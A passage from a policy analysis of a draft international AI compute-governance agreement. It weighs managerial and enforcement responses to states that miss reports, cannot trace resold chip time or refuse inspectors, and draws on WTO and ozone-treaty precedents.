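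Kenya is also the only African member of the network, and it has attracted far more customs aid projects than Sierra Leone or Chad. Even if Kenya can manage the user state's duties with some help, states that donors overlook may not be able to. The secretariat should therefore distribute help itself, starting with the states that have asked for it and received none.

### A user state that sends no report

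Suppose a user state names a contact, who later leaves the ministry. The secretariat then receives no incident reports or yearly returns from that state for two years.

On the managerial view, this is to be expected from a ministry with so few people. The secretariat would find out who took over, complete the return with that person by telephone and perhaps pay part of a salary. Supporters of the enforcement view would agree that the government gains almost nothing from silence, but they would point out that naming a new contact takes no resources, so lack of capacity is no excuse for not doing it. They would withhold something ministers want, such as a place in a shared chip pool, until the government named someone.

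The draft follows the combined view by offering help first and suspending the state's vote later, while incident warnings continue. This won't work if the government doesn't care about its vote, and many newcomers to AI talks might not. Nothing in the draft will get a report from a country in the middle of a civil war.

Members can probably accept that. Developers, nurses and journalists could still report directly, so the secretariat would hear about some incidents, though it couldn't tell how common incidents were.

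### A transit state that cannot trace resold computing power

A company registered in a transit state buys chip time from a data centre in a host state and resells it to a firm in a third country. That firm sells it to someone else. By year six the transit state should be able to name the final customer, but it can't because its company registry holds only a name and a lawyer's address.

Managerial theorists would see both weak capacity and an unclear rule, since three governments could each think that tracing the customer was another's job. They would settle which government is responsible, lend the registry some investigators and allow more time. Enforcement theorists would give more weight to the fees the state earns from companies that came there because nobody asks questions. More training would not change that, but losing access to chips and foreign data centres might.

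Under the draft, the state first gets help and a new deadline, and then loses access to chip imports. That penalty would not affect this reseller, because it never imported a chip. The company could also move its registration within days to a country outside the agreement.

It would be better to put the main duty on the host, because its data centre can refuse to serve a customer. The host could require every reseller to identify any final customer that uses more than 100,000 chip hours a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2.8 million hours on H100s, so a buyer who wanted to stay anonymous would have to pose as about 28 unrelated customers and get their chips to work together. The transit state's registry would then only have to confirm that the companies exist. If the data centre is outside the agreement, though, neither version of the rule applies to it, and members can only control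 the sale of chips.

### A host state that refuses inspectors

Now suppose a host with a site of 40,000 H100s turns inspectors away and says they would steal its developer's secrets.

The fear may be sincere. A managerial secretariat would offer to send inspectors from a country the host trusts, cover the screens, and limit the visit to counting chips and reading the log of their use. It would also allow time to negotiate these terms. But a site of that size can perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so it could complete about sixty such runs during six months of talks.

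The enforcement view is more convincing here. The host only has to let inspectors in, so it does not lack the capacity to comply, and it could gain a great deal by hiding a training run. Other members would stop selling it chips and keep its models off their markets until it admitted the inspectors.

A combined approach would still offer restricted access, but with a deadline of two weeks instead of six months. The market ban would cover any model trained at the site after the refusal, so the developer would gain nothing by delaying. The current draft does not do this, because Article 7 sets out the same steps for a refused inspection as for a late form. It needs a separate fast procedure for refused inspections.

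Even with that change, a market ban has no effect on a model that the host's government or army keeps for its own use. Refusing to sell the host more chips doesn't stop it from using the 40,000 already there. If the host is the United States or China, most members depend on it for models, chips or trade, and would hesitate to vote for any penalty. Only the other of those two countries could make a serious threat, which would be to refuse inspections too and resume whatever training the agreement had restrained. The threat might deter the host from refusing inspections, but if it failed, carrying it out would end the agreement.

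### Whether lighter duties reward weakness

Graded duties give governments a reason not to build their own capacity. A state with no testers gets free ones from the secretariat and loses them once it hires its own. WTO members have long had a similar quarrel, because each decides for itself whether it is a developing country and so qualifies for easier terms. *Developing country status in the WTO* (2024) refers to a "pretend" culture and raises the question of whether the practice could make the organisation irrelevant.

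The customs agreement gives some evidence about how much countries understate their capacity. Hillberry and Zurita examined the choices of 113 developing countries and found that richer countries accepted many more duties immediately. They estimate that doubling income per person added about 25 of the 238 commitments to category A. Countries also differed mainly in how many commitments they accepted, not in which ones. If governments had mostly been avoiding inconvenient rules, their lists should have varied more in content, because different rules are inconvenient in different places. Their choices look more like honest estimates of capacity.

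Some countries even gave up the advantage. The WTO reports that 13 developing members carried out 41 category C measures with their own money. But that is under 4 percent of the measures in the category, and faster customs were in those countries' own interest. A host with a valuable model has a much stronger reason to claim it lacks capacity, and would do so for the duties that matter most. The draft therefore doesn't let hosts postpone testing or inspection.

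A government that says it cannot inspect a site has to let foreign staff do it, which should also discourage governments with something to hide from making that claim. Other governments dislike relying on foreigners for different reasons. Eswatini has opened an AI standards centre partly to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

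The four-year limit on help reduces what a state can gain by waiting to build its own safety office. If the office would cost a user state $420,000 a year, waiting saves it at most about $1.7 million. The delayed ozone schedule also had fixed end dates. But members could vote to extend the limit, and the 364 extension requests under the customs agreement suggest that many would ask for more time. Tapering the help over two years after a state hires its own staff would work better than ending it on the day they start.

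None of this deals with a government that leaves its complaints line unanswered because its own welfare ministry uses a faulty model. Lighter duties make this neglect easier to excuse, but equal duties would not make the government answer the line, just as giving every country the same deadline did not produce the laboratories that the International Health Regulations required.
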